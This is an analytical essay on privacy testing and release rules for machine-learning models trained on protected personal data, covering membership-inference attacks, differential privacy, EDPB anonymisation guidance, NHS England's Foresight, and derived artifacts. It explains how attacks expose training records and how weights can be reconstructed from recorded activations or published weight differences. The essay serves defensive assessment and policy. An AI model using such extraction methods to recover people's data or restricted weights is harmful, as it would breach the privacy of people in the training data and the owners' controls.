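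If the checker gets exactly one flag, as she would expect from a harmless model, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.37% of the records are exposed to this attack. That could still be three or four people in 1,000, and the limit again depends on the attack never missing. She would not release a table that she knew revealed the salaries of three of 1,000 people.

Bias can be just as serious. Brännvall and colleagues tested one attack on an image dataset, allowing it to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. It identified 12.9% of the training records when they used 64 extra models for comparison, but only 9.2% or 2.7% when they used 8, depending on how they did the calculation. An enclave that trained fewer models to save money could therefore report less than a quarter of the risk that a better-funded tester would find.

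The choice of non-members also affects the result. If the comparison records are a few years newer than the training records, a test may separate the two by date alone, without using any information from the model. Das and colleagues, whose work Brännvall and colleagues cite, examined eight published collections of test data. On all eight, a method that did not use the model did better than the attacks that researchers had been evaluating. An enclave can avoid this problem by setting aside records at random before training, which is an advantage of testing inside the enclave.

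To measure an attack's sensitivity, a tester needs cases where the answer is known. One method is to insert made-up records, known as canaries, into the training data and count how many the attack finds, much as a human checker can be tested by slipping faulty tables into the queue. If the attack finds only 1 in 20 canaries, its failure to flag real patients is very little evidence that the model doesn't expose them. The canaries should resemble the people most at risk, and the tester has to assume that the attack would find those people's records about as often as it finds the canaries.

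SACRO-ML's simulated attacks are useful under this approach, but their results are incomplete evidence. DARE UK had recommended reporting confidence intervals where possible, but Brännvall and colleagues note that the paper describing SACRO-ML doesn't include them. They also know of no arrangement for organisations to compare their privacy tests, as accredited laboratories compare their methods. The proposal to treat attacks as measurements seems right, but these gaps mean enclaves can't yet fully adopt it.

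### The people an average hides

People with unusual records are usually the most exposed. A model can predict a typical patient's outcome from thousands of similar patients, so including her record hardly changes the model. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may be the only source of information about that combination, so her record can have a large effect on the model's predictions for similar patients.

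Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues that tested an attack for identifying the records a model was trained on. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag one in 1,000 records outside the training data, it identified 4% of the training records overall, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone was in the data. If the attack flags a person it would catch 4% of the time, the attacker's estimate rises to about 29%. If it flags the most exposed person, the estimate rises to about 91%. A report that gave only the 4% figure would be accurate about the dataset as a whole but seriously misleading about the most exposed person's risk.

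The obvious solution, testing each record separately, is difficult to do well. The tester has to train many models to get a reliable estimate for one person, and Wang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same attack flag largely different sets of people.

Removing the most exposed records doesn't necessarily help either. Carlini and colleagues deleted the most exposed tenth of records and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe before were now exposed, which they called the onion effect. This probably happens because a record is unusual only in comparison with the others, so deleting the most unusual ones makes different records stand out.

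Releasing a trained model also makes it harder to deal with people who later withdraw consent. Brännvall and colleagues imagine someone who does so after a company has released a model trained on her data. The company's earlier test found no significant leakage on average, but an average gives little information about the leakage of her data in particular. The company can't run a new test if it has deleted the training data, and it can't recall the copies of the model either way.

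### Training with differential privacy

A researcher can limit the influence of every record during training. At each step, the program caps how much any one record can change the weights, adds random noise, and updates the total privacy loss ε. The resulting guarantee covers the finished weights, however many questions an attacker asks and whatever attacks people invent later. This makes it the most suitable protection for a file that nobody can recall after its release.

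A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Brännvall and colleagues report guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a value of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and that values below 1 are reasonable. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20. With an ε of 8, the guarantee hardly restricts what an outsider can infer, because one who thought there was a 50% chance that a woman was in the data could become up to 99.97% sure.

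The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If a patient has 50 hospital visits and each is a separate record, a guarantee of 0.1 per record allows a total privacy loss of up to 5 for her. A checker who saw only the 0.1 would greatly overestimate her protection.

Researchers use large values because the noise makes models less accurate. DARE UK concluded in 2022 that acceptable privacy "typically leads to an unacceptable compromise in accuracy". Four years later, Brännvall and colleagues report that a strict limit often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. In a medical model, the noise probably reduces accuracy most for unusual patients, because it is designed to hide whatever comes from only a few records. Doctors may most need help with these patients.

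Less demanding methods exist, but they come without a guarantee. Researchers can use settings that discourage overfitting, which worked well for Preen and Smith's tree-based models. Another proposed method gives the most exposed records less weight during training and adds some noise. It reduced the risk on one benchmark without a significant loss of accuracy, but the researchers measured the risk with the same attack before and after, so a different attack might show less improvement.

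A loose guarantee can still be useful when combined with an attack test. The guarantee sets an upper limit on how much the model reveals, and a successful attack sets a lower limit. If an attack on inserted records reveals more than the guarantee allows, the program must contain a mistake. If it reveals much less, the true risk may be well below the upper limit, or the attack may be weak.

### Language models

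These methods are hardest to apply to language models. LiRA would require the tester to train many more models of the same kind, which is often too expensive. Duan and colleagues tried five simpler attacks on the text used for large models' initial training. Brännvall and colleagues report that the attacks did little better than guessing in most settings, though Duan and colleagues acknowledged that stronger ones might do better.

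The result is different for a language model fine-tuned on a smaller collection of text, which is what an enclave is more likely to produce. Mattern and colleagues attacked such a model using a comparison model trained on text from the same source, and identified 18.9% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. When they trained the comparison model on similar text from elsewhere, they identified only 4.9%. A hospital that tested its model with public medical text might therefore greatly underestimate how many records someone with access to the hospital's own letters could identify.

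It is also unclear what such a test should look for. DARE UK points out that a test for exact matches would treat an X-ray with one altered pixel as a different record, even though it shows the same patient. A letter with one changed word raises the same problem. GRAIMATTER left images out of its recommendations because the project was short, and it tested its attacks only on tables of health data.

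If an enclave can't establish that a model is safe, it can keep the weights on its own server and let approved people send queries. DARE UK recommends considering this when other controls are insufficient. The enclave can then limit what each user asks, watch for suspicious patterns, and shut down access if someone discovers a new attack. Some risk remains because some membership attacks work even when the model returns only a category, such as "high risk", without a probability. Users also keep the answers they receive and can apply better attacks to them later.

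## Rules for models derived from protected personal data

A hospital that has trained a model on its patients' records can either clear the model or place it under an inherited restriction. Clearance means deciding that the model carries no meaningful risk and letting it circulate without conditions. An inherited restriction applies the records' access conditions to the model, so only people approved to use the records can use the model.

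Enclaves routinely clear tables for release, and anyone can read a published table without approval. Practice varies for models. EU law on health data requires clearance before anything leaves an enclave, while NHS England has kept a very large model inside one. UK Biobank lets its researchers share a model only if they judge that it can't reproduce participants' data.

### Anonymous for whom?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, doesn't apply to anonymous data. If a hospital can establish that a model is anonymous, the regulation no longer limits who may have it. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, proposed a way to decide whether a model is anonymous in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, and a final version is to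 follow. Much of the text of such drafts usually survives, according to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Suppose a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patients' records with the names removed. The hospital can still match the extracts to its patients, so they are personal data for the hospital. They are anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way of matching them.

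An assessor must therefore first ask who will receive the data. The EU's Court of Justice once ruled on whether a press release contained personal data. Press releases are written for journalists, so the court considered what an investigative journalist could find out, which is more than an average reader could. Weights on a public website would have to be anonymous to at least as wide an audience.

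This creates a problem at the airlock. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model inside a telecom operator's enclave. The customer records have no names, and the company can't bring in other data to match them with, so the records may well be anonymous for the company. But the model will go to people outside, who may have other data and better tools. Brännvall and colleagues conclude that a finding that the records are anonymous carries over to the model only if its recipients can do no more to identify customers than the people inside could. Otherwise, the reviewer has to assess the model separately.

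The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. An assessor can ignore a method of identifying people if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or is illegal. The EDPB accepts illegality as a reason only where the law actually stops people. Evidence that others have broken the same law in comparable situations counts against relying on that law.

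A contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A licence that forbids users to attack a model can support technical protections, but it can't make the model anonymous. This seems right given what happened at UK Biobank, where researchers were under contract when participants' data went on sale.

The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify anyone, since motives are hard to demonstrate and can change. It allows assessors to compare the cost of an attack with the value of what the attacker would learn. Even so, its approach is stricter than ordinary output checking, in which checkers assume that researchers are honest and consider how plausible a breach is. A European enclave that followed the draft closely would probably refuse some results that British checkers release.

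### Three criteria and a comparison

The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymity:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of characteristics that belongs to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data with other information about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, the assessor has to look further, because people may still not be identifiable.

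The No Inference criterion matters most for trained models, since most of them don't contain records that someone could isolate or match. It is also hard to apply, because a useful model lets people draw conclusions about almost anyone. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. The conclusion affects her, but none of the records were hers. The EDPB doesn't count applying a general pattern in this way as a meaningful inference from the data.

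An assessor can tell a general pattern from a leak by comparing two versions of the model trained the same way, one on all the data and one on the data without a particular patient's records. If both versions support the same conclusion about the patient, it can't depend on her records. If only the first supports it, the model reveals something about her in particular.

Suppose A(D′), the model trained without a patient's records, gives her a 30% chance of having epilepsy, based on patients like her. If A(D), the model trained with her records, gives 32%, including them made hardly any difference. If A(D) gives 95%, the model has more or less disclosed her diagnosis. The EDPB asks whether the two conclusions are "significantly different" but sets no threshold, so it is unclear how an assessor should judge a result of 45%.

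Differential privacy limits this difference for every patient at once, so it could serve as a guarantee. The likelihood ratio attack tries to detect the difference, so it could serve as a test. The draft doesn't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for the privacy loss.

Like the ratio test for attribute inference, the comparison seems to permit class disclosure, because removing one member of a large group barely changes the model. But in one of the EDPB's own examples, a manager knows that everyone on a team answered a survey and sees that nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The manager learns that each team member is critical of the culture, and the EDPB treats this as information about each person. It would help if the final version explained how the comparison applies when everyone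 in a group has the same characteristic.

The risk has to be insignificant for every person in the data. A hospital with a table of records could handle a few exposed patients' rows separately and treat the rest as anonymous. It can't separate patients this way in a model, because training mixes everyone's data in the same weights, so one exposed patient would probably make the whole model personal data.

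An attack counts only if the attacker can tell when it has worked. In another EDPB example, someone estimates the salary of every employee in a large organisation and gets one right, but can't tell which. That isn't enough to identify anyone. By the same reasoning, an attack that flags 25 patients as being in the training data when only one of them was might not count, while an attack that is almost always right about one unusual patient would.

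### What a reviewer asks for

The EDPB had already addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Brännvall and colleagues report that the EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting a person's data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. The EDPB accepts tests against known attacks only as evidence that the model resists those attacks. It expects developers to document who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what they found.

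The opinion allows for different amounts of testing, since a model that stays inside a company may carry less risk than a published one. But neither the opinion's standard nor the 2026 draft settles exactly what an assessor should compare. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't specify whether "data" means a model's weights or its answers.

The difference matters to a company that wants to offer customers a model trained on personal data, because it can either ship the weights or keep them and offer a restricted query service. The same model could therefore count as personal data when the company ships the weights but as anonymous when customers can only query it. Treating the two as separate releases seems the only sensible reading, because an attacker can do much more with the weights than with restricted queries.

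The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation on the use of health data, lets researchers work with personal data inside a secure processing environment but download only non-personal data. A public authority called a health data access body must review each download request. The regulation makes no exception for a model that is very useful and only slightly risky. If the reviewer can't establish that the model is anonymous, it has to stay inside the enclave and remain subject to its restrictions.

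Finland provides an example of such a review. On its form for exporting models, Findata asks researchers how they built the model and how they intend to use it, along with a single question about attack tests.

Intended use matters if Findata is judging whether a model is anonymous for a particular recipient, but much less if the model will circulate freely. A hospital that downloads a model to predict waiting times may be harmless, but it can't guarantee how later recipients will use their copies. A recipient's plans are therefore weak evidence for clearing a model, and a reviewer who relies on them should also control where the model goes next.

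One advantage of the form is that researchers can complete it without training dozens of extra models. The EDPB also lists factors that an assessor can judge without running an attack, including how many people are in the data, how much information the data contain about each person, and how detailed that information is. It doesn't specify when these factors are enough on their own.

### Foresight

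NHS England's Foresight is a good test of both approaches because it is large, potentially useful, and trained on data from people who mostly didn't know about it. It predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides about the project, describes an earlier version trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London.

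For the national version, researchers from University College London and King's College London worked in NHS England's enclave. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or about 175 per person. The events include hospital admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but couldn't see the data or the model.

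According to NHS England, the trained model always stays in the enclave, and only approved researchers can use it there. According to the slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025), the model's predictions stay there too. This is the simplest form of inherited restriction, because there are no copies outside the enclave and only one place to guard.

Clearing Foresight would be very difficult. Even if NHS England could afford to train the extra models for an attack test, the test could miss about 20,000 exposed people, which is its detection limit of 36 in 100,000 scaled up to 57 million. The European standard requires the risk to be insignificant for each of them. That standard doesn't bind NHS England, since Britain has left the EU, but a British reviewer would face the same detection limit.

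Doctors objected to Foresight in 2025 for a different reason. Family doctors' records had become available to researchers for work on Covid, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that these records were being used to train an AI model (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The committee also called on NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project.

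In July, medConfidential (2025) complained to the Commissioner that the project had skipped a review required for work with family doctors' records. According to the group's own account, *The Adolescent Health Study*, the Commissioner found NHS England legally responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute whose data centre had arranged the researchers' access. The group disputes this, arguing that the institute made the decisions.

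The doctors objected to what the researchers were using the records for. An attack test couldn't have settled that objection, because a model that reveals nothing about any patient can still come from a use that nobody agreed to. Clearing the model would have made the problem worse, because a cleared model circulates without conditions, including the condition that it serve Covid research. A restriction inherited from the records can preserve limits on what the model is used for, as well as confidentiality.

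NHS England's data advisory group seems to have taken a similar view when it reviewed eight other projects that used the same data. According to minutes quoted by medConfidential, it advised that published outputs "would need to flow from COVID-19 purposes". An output checker would not normally refuse a harmless table because of its subject, though the US Census Bureau does refuse results outside the project it approved.

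Permitted purposes can also change. medConfidential reports that a new government direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the family doctors' records. If the conditions on using Foresight follow those on its data, researchers might now be able to use it for more than Covid without retraining it, though they would still need approval. In 2026, medConfidential still described the project as paused.

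According to an August 2026 preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and measured how well they predicted outcomes, but had not asked to export even the summary results when the pause came. The public therefore had enthusiastic publicity about what the model could do, but no checked figures to compare it with. The rule that keeps the weights inside the enclave contributed less to this than the pause and the researchers' own timing, since summary results could have gone through ordinary output checking.

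The rule does have other drawbacks. NHS England hopes to test Foresight in other nations, which would mean either moving the weights to another enclave or bringing those nations' patient data to this one. Doctors could use Foresight's predictions for their own patients only if someone connected the model to hospitals' systems, and research enclaves exist to prevent such connections.

medConfidential would accept these limits. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that researchers can do all the abstract testing for clinical safety inside the enclave, and that what should leave is "the new knowledge, not the large model itself". Its example is the RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments, which found that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and change what they prescribed.

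This works well when researchers use the model to discover something they can write down, but badly when the benefit comes from using the model itself. If Foresight can predict one patient's heart attack from a pattern across 175 events, there may be no short finding that would let her doctor make the same prediction. Keeping the model inside protects the people in the data, but it may deprive some of them of better care.

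### If attacks improve

The EDPB expects identification to become easier over time, partly because AI agents will reduce the time and expense of attacks. If the risk is no longer insignificant, data that were anonymous become personal again, and whoever is responsible for them is accountable for any further use. The EDPB therefore recommends reassessing the risk periodically.

Reassessment helps if a company runs the model as a query service, because the company can restrict the answers, retrain the model or shut it down. It does very little once the weights are published. Suppose a company clears a model in 2026 and publishes it, and in 2029 someone discovers an attack that recovers patients' diagnoses from it. The company can delete its own copy, but by then thousands of other people may have copies and be holding personal data without knowing it.

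The company could retrain its model without the data of patients who ask to be removed, but this is expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to remove a person's influence from the existing weights. Brännvall and colleagues point out that these methods are hard to verify, since someone has to run another test to check whether the influence is gone. Neither retraining nor these methods change the copies of the model that other people hold.

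A reviewer can allow for future attacks by testing the model against an attacker who knows more than any real one would. Brännvall and colleagues note that this test accounts for attackers with better information but may not account for better attack methods. A differential privacy guarantee covers both but reduces the model's accuracy.

### If copies multiply

An inherited restriction avoids the need to predict future attacks, but someone has to enforce it for as long as the model exists. Enforcing it means knowing who has a copy, approving new users, and making sure people delete their copies when their projects end. This is manageable when the only copy is on one server, as with Foresight.

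Keeping a model restricted becomes much harder as it spreads. Suppose 20 hospitals each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one hospital loses control of its copy within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The restriction would still formally apply after that, but in practice it would limit only people willing to obey it.

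Under the draft European guidelines, a hospital could send a model to another enclave if the model is anonymous for the people who work there. That finding would hold only for that recipient, so it wouldn't clear the model for release elsewhere. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the model on to someone who could identify patients, the EDPB would treat the model as personal data for both the hospital and the recipient. The second enclave would therefore need its own airlock, because a promise not to share the weights wouldn't be enough.

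A hospital that starts by applying the training data's restrictions to a model can still clear the model later, once researchers have attacked it for several years or developed better tests, but it can't restrict the model again after releasing it. This is a strong reason to keep the weights of a large model trained on medical records inside the enclave at first, even if nobody has yet extracted anything from them. The reason is weaker for a regression with a few coefficients, because statisticians already understand its risks.

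The restriction also needs a limit, because researchers could never publish a table of Foresight's error rates if everything made with the model inherited its conditions. But if the restriction covered only the weights, a researcher could train a second model to imitate Foresight's predictions and ask to take it out of the enclave. The second model would contain none of Foresight's weights, but it might have learned some of the same facts about patients.

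## What counts as derived from restricted weights, and what is being protected

Protecting patients would give NHS England good reason to keep an imitation of Foresight inside the enclave. If it only wanted to stop people from copying the weights, it could let researchers take the imitation out.

### What the owner wants to protect

An owner may want to protect the parameter values themselves. Training a large model is expensive, and anyone who obtains the values gets the model without paying to train it. They can also study it for as long as they like and look for ways around its safeguards.

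Other owners worry more about what the model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. That ability would be just as dangerous in a model with different weights. The weights may also contain people's personal data, memorised in training, and those people deserve protection however little the owner values the model.

An output can be harmless in one of these respects and harmful in another. Suppose a researcher at the laboratory with the restricted language model asks to take out three files:

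- One weight matrix, so that other people can check her analysis of it. It contains 16.8 million exact parameter values, but the whole model has 100 billion, and nobody can do much with 0.02% of them.
- 5,000 worked examples in which the model finds and exploits a security flaw. They contain no parameter values, but someone could train another model on them.
- A conversation in which the model recites a private person's address and diagnosis. It teaches nobody a skill and reveals nothing about the weights, but it is a serious breach of that person's privacy.

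A reviewer who looked only for parameter values would block the matrix and release the worked examples and the conversation. The reviewer also has to consider who might want each output. A rival company would want the parameter values, a criminal would want the worked examples, and the diagnosis would interest the person's employer or neighbours.

### Three questions about an artifact

Taken literally, the term "derived artifact" covers even a table of benchmark scores, which are a model's results on standard tests, so a restriction on every derived artifact would stop researchers from publishing anything. Three questions help to identify the artifacts that carry part of the model with them:

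- Does it contain the parameters?
- Does it need the parameters to work?
- Does it reproduce the model's abilities without them?

| Artifact | Contains the parameters? | Needs them to work? | Reproduces the abilities without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Yes, approximately | No | Yes |
| Merged fine-tune | Yes, slightly changed | No | Yes |
| Adapter file | No | Yes | No |
| Recorded internal activations | No, but may reveal them | No | No, but may help to train a model that does |
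| Small model trained on 10,000 answers | No | No | Perhaps in part |
| Table of benchmark scores | No | No | No |

A file can "contain" a model without holding exactly the same numbers. A common way to compress a model is to store each weight with 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts a 200-gigabyte file to about 50. A weight of 0.5173 might become 0.5. Almost every value changes, but the compressed model usually behaves much like the original. A network's internal units also have no fixed order, so someone could rearrange them, moving most of the numbers to new places in the file without changing the model's answers. A reviewer who compared the altered file with the original number by number would find little resemblance.

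A researcher makes a merged fine-tune by adding an adapter's changes, BA, to the original weights, W, and saving the sum as a single matrix. The result is a complete working model, and most of its values are close to the original ones. If she also publishes the adapter, anyone can subtract BA and recover W almost exactly, much as comparing two published averages can reveal one person's pay.

Averaging two models doesn't hide the restricted one either. If a researcher averages the restricted weights W with a public model's weights V, the result is M = (W + V)/2, and anyone can calculate W = 2M − V.

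An adapter file is useless without the base model, so it poses little risk if the only copy of that model is on the laboratory's server. But if someone has stolen the weights, an adapter that removes safeguards would help the thief. The reviewer therefore has to know who holds the base model as well as what is in the file.

Internal activations are the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Researchers record them to study how the model works. These recordings can reveal the model's weights, even though they look more like experimental data than like a model. Suppose one step of the model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers, x, by the matrix W to produce another list of the same length, y. If a researcher records both lists, each pair gives 4,096 equations about the entries of W. W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 4,096 pairs are enough to solve for all of them, provided that no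 input is a weighted sum of the others.

A language model produces one such pair for each token, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word. In principle, recordings from about 3,000 words could therefore reveal the whole matrix. Rounding would make the answer less exact, and an attacker would probably need more text. The calculation would be impossible if the researcher recorded only x, or published only averages over many texts. A reviewer would need to know where in the model she made the recordings and how many there are, and she could easily supply both.

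The small model trained on 10,000 answers is the hardest case, because what it can do after training depends on the answers, the small model itself and the training method. If the answers are all about chemistry, the small model might become good at chemistry and remain poor at everything else. A researcher might instead use the same answers to train a detector that recognises when the restricted model is wrong. The detector would be derived from the restricted model just as directly, but it couldn't perform the restricted model's tasks.

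A reviewer has to test for personal data separately, because the answers to the three questions don't show whether an output contains any. An adapter trained on hospital letters may reveal information about patients who never appeared in the base model's training data, and a published answer may repeat a memorised phone number.

### LLaMA and the released differences

In 2023, researchers faced the problem of an artifact that needs restricted weights to work. Meta released its language model LLaMA that February through a research access programme with limited places. Within weeks, someone had leaked the weights online, according to a history of Meta's models by the AI company Miraflow.

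Research teams were fine-tuning LLaMA and wanted to share the results. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University made Alpaca by training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, according to the European Open Source AI Index. LMSYS, another group, made the chat assistant Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, according to the group's *Vicuna Model Card*. Both models were complete sets of weights that differed only slightly from LLaMA's, so publishing them would have meant publishing something very close to LLaMA.

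Both teams instead published the differences between their own model's weights and the corresponding weights in LLaMA. If a weight was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.43 in Alpaca, the published file contained 0.03. Someone with LLaMA could add the file to it and get Alpaca, and Stanford supplied a short program for doing so. The file was useless without LLaMA. LMSYS said it released Vicuna this way "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

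A difference of this kind needs the original weights to work, as an adapter does, but it contains as many numbers as the full model. A reviewer at an airlock therefore couldn't tell it from a complete model by its size.

The method was a good way to respect a restriction on parameter values, because it let Stanford and LMSYS share their work without giving LLaMA to anyone who didn't already have it. But people with a leaked copy could apply the differences as easily as approved researchers could, so the method did little to control who got a working chat assistant. It also depended on nobody publishing the rebuilt models, since anyone with Vicuna could subtract the published differences and recover LLaMA.

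Vicuna also shows that a model can derive from more than one source. It contained LLaMA's parameters in altered form, and the shared conversations it was trained on were mostly with OpenAI's ChatGPT. If Vicuna learned to answer as ChatGPT does, it reproduced some of ChatGPT's abilities without containing any of ChatGPT's weights. Publishing only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's protected LLaMA's weights, but not whatever Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT.

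### How licences define a derivative

Most existing definitions of what counts as derived from a model come from licences for models that anyone can download. These licences mainly limit what people do with a model, so they didn't have to cover which files could leave an enclave. Their definitions set out which things made from the model the licence conditions also apply to.

The OpenRAIL licences of August 2022 have one of the broadest definitions of a derivative. It covers any modification of the model, and any other model created by transferring patterns from its weights, activations or output so that it will "perform similarly to the Model". This explicitly includes training on generated data. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted its version from the licence for its language model BLOOM, and CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) applies the same definition to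 an image generator. Anyone who shares a derivative must pass on the same restrictions on use, such as the ban on giving medical advice.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, have a similar definition for all Gemma models except Gemma 4, which has its own licence. But Google adds that outputs are not derivatives and claims no rights in them. A researcher can therefore publish 10,000 of Gemma's answers without conditions, but if she trains a model on them to imitate Gemma, that model is subject to the terms. If Google ended her licence for a breach, she would have to delete that model as well as her copy of Gemma.

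These definitions depend on purpose. A student model is a derivative if someone trained it "in order to" make it perform similarly to the original. The detector of wrong answers probably wouldn't count, which seems right, because it doesn't replace the original. But a reviewer can't tell from a file why it was made. A student trained for a harmless reason could still acquire most of the teacher's abilities, and someone could misstate the reason.

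Meta's rules have changed more than once. Meta prohibited using Llama 2's output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Since Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers have been allowed to use output to improve other models if they credit Llama.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not define "derivative works", but it sets different rules for two situations. A developer who distributes something that contains Llama must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". A developer who only trains another model on Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of that model's name. The naming rule applies whatever the new model is for, so it would cover the detector too. Meta explains that a model trained on generated data might not be based on Llama or incorporate it. This is close to the distinction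 between containing the parameters and reproducing the abilities, and it is much easier to apply than a test of similarity. But these rules protect only Meta's credit for the work, and attribution would not protect against a dangerous ability.

It is uncertain whether a licence can bind a student model at all. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant compares a clause restricting student models to graphics software whose maker claims control over every picture drawn with it. Another replies that the clause is narrower, because it concerns one kind of new model and binds people who accepted it when they downloaded the original. The second participant concedes that the clause wouldn't bind someone who collected published answers and never saw the licence, and that proving which model a student had learned from would be very expensive.

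A laboratory can hold its approved researcher to a contract, but once she publishes 10,000 answers from the model, strangers who have agreed to nothing can train their own models on them. If the laboratory wants to prevent imitation, it has to decide at the airlock whether to release the answers, because it can't rely on a definition of derivatives to restrict models trained on them afterwards.

### AlphaFold 3

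AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is a closer precedent because its developers give the weights only to approved applicants. Its code is public, but a researcher who wants the weights must apply with an organisational email address and details of a non-commercial organisation, such as a university. According to the application form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to respond within three business days.

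Approved researchers receive their own copy of the parameters, which the terms allow them to share within their organisation but not outside it. Each file contains an identifier specific to the application, and Google keeps records of access and downloads so it can investigate violations. Google relies on the contract and the possibility of tracing a leaked copy, whereas an enclave would keep the parameters on its own server and check what came out.

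According to its *AlphaFold 3* page, the Ohio Supercomputer Center no longer keeps a central copy of the parameters because of the terms, so users must download their own. A rule meant to limit copying has probably increased the number of copies at this centre, although Google can connect each one to an applicant.

The predictions can circulate much more freely. Researchers may publish, share and adapt them, but they must tell readers that Google's output terms still apply. Nobody may use the predictions commercially or to train a structure-prediction model similar to AlphaFold 3. Anyone can read a published structure, but these restrictions carry over to anyone who uses it.

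A single structure predicted by AlphaFold 3 contains none of the model's parameters, can be used without them, and can't predict anything. Google restricts it anyway, presumably because many thousands of structures could train a competitor. The rule suits that concern better than a review of each file would, because no single structure would cause the harm. The rule seems to allow a non-commercial model with a different task, such as predicting which mutations cause disease, even if the researcher trained it on AlphaFold 3's structures.

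People who wanted to comply have still been unsure where the boundary lies. Google also offers AlphaFold 3 through a website, whose terms forbid using predictions in automated systems that predict how a protein binds to other molecules. In *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, the user SuhasSrinivasan (2024) asked whether this ban also applied to the downloadable version, since that version's terms didn't mention it. Another user repeated the question a month later, and a member of the AlphaFold team replied that they needed to consult their lawyers. An output checker applying the rule would have had the same difficulty.

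AlphaGenome is a Google DeepMind model that makes predictions from DNA sequences. The December 2025 version of its *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* lets researchers pass on the parameters, and modified versions of them, for non-commercial use under the same terms. It defines things derived from the parameters separately from things derived from the output. A graph of predictions counts as derived from the output, but a model trained to perform like AlphaGenome counts as derived from the parameters, even if its developer trained it on descriptions or adaptations of the predictions instead of the predictions themselves.

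This seems a better definition than one that covers only direct outputs, which a developer could get around by rewriting the predictions before training on them. But the same company treats the parameters of two scientific models quite differently, so the technical relationship between a model and an artifact isn't enough to decide the question, and the owner also has to decide what it is worried about.

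### No agreed unit of harm

Enclaves may set different minimum group sizes, such as 5 or 10, but they all count people or firms.

The same unit works for personal data in weights. A reviewer can ask how many people an adapter or a set of answers exposes, although finding out may be difficult. Parameter values and abilities have no equally natural unit.

A reviewer could calculate the share of parameter values that an output reveals. This would give the wrong answer for the compressed copy, which may contain almost no exact values but works as a model, and for the single matrix, which contains millions of exact values but does nothing by itself. A better measure might be how much money an outsider would save by using the artifact instead of training a model from scratch. That would require an estimate of what the outsider could achieve with public models, which would soon be out of date.

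Abilities are harder still, because the OpenRAIL, Gemma and AlphaGenome terms set no threshold for "perform similarly." Suppose the restricted model scores 80% on a chemistry test and a small public model scores 40%. After training on 10,000 of the restricted model's answers, the small model scores 60%, closing half the gap. Someone has to decide whether that counts as performing similarly, and whether another model trained on the restricted model's answers is more or less similar if it scores 79% in chemistry but fails every other subject.

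A test score also doesn't directly measure harm. An improvement from 40% to 60% might help nobody do anything dangerous, or it might include the one step that a criminal had been missing. If a public model reaches 65% the following year, the student will no longer offer any advantage on this test. Statisticians also have to consider what readers already know, but they can at least identify the fact they are protecting.

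The loss is also gradual. A student model learns almost nothing from one answer, and it usually doesn't acquire the ability at any particular answer. Enclaves have a similar problem when individually safe results add up to an unsafe set, but there the end result is a record about a person, which a checker can recognise.

Owners don't consider every imitation of their models harmful. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it had trained on the outputs of another of its models, Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*. Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). Muse Glimmer would clearly be a derivative under an OpenRAIL-style definition, but Meta still chose to make it available to anyone.

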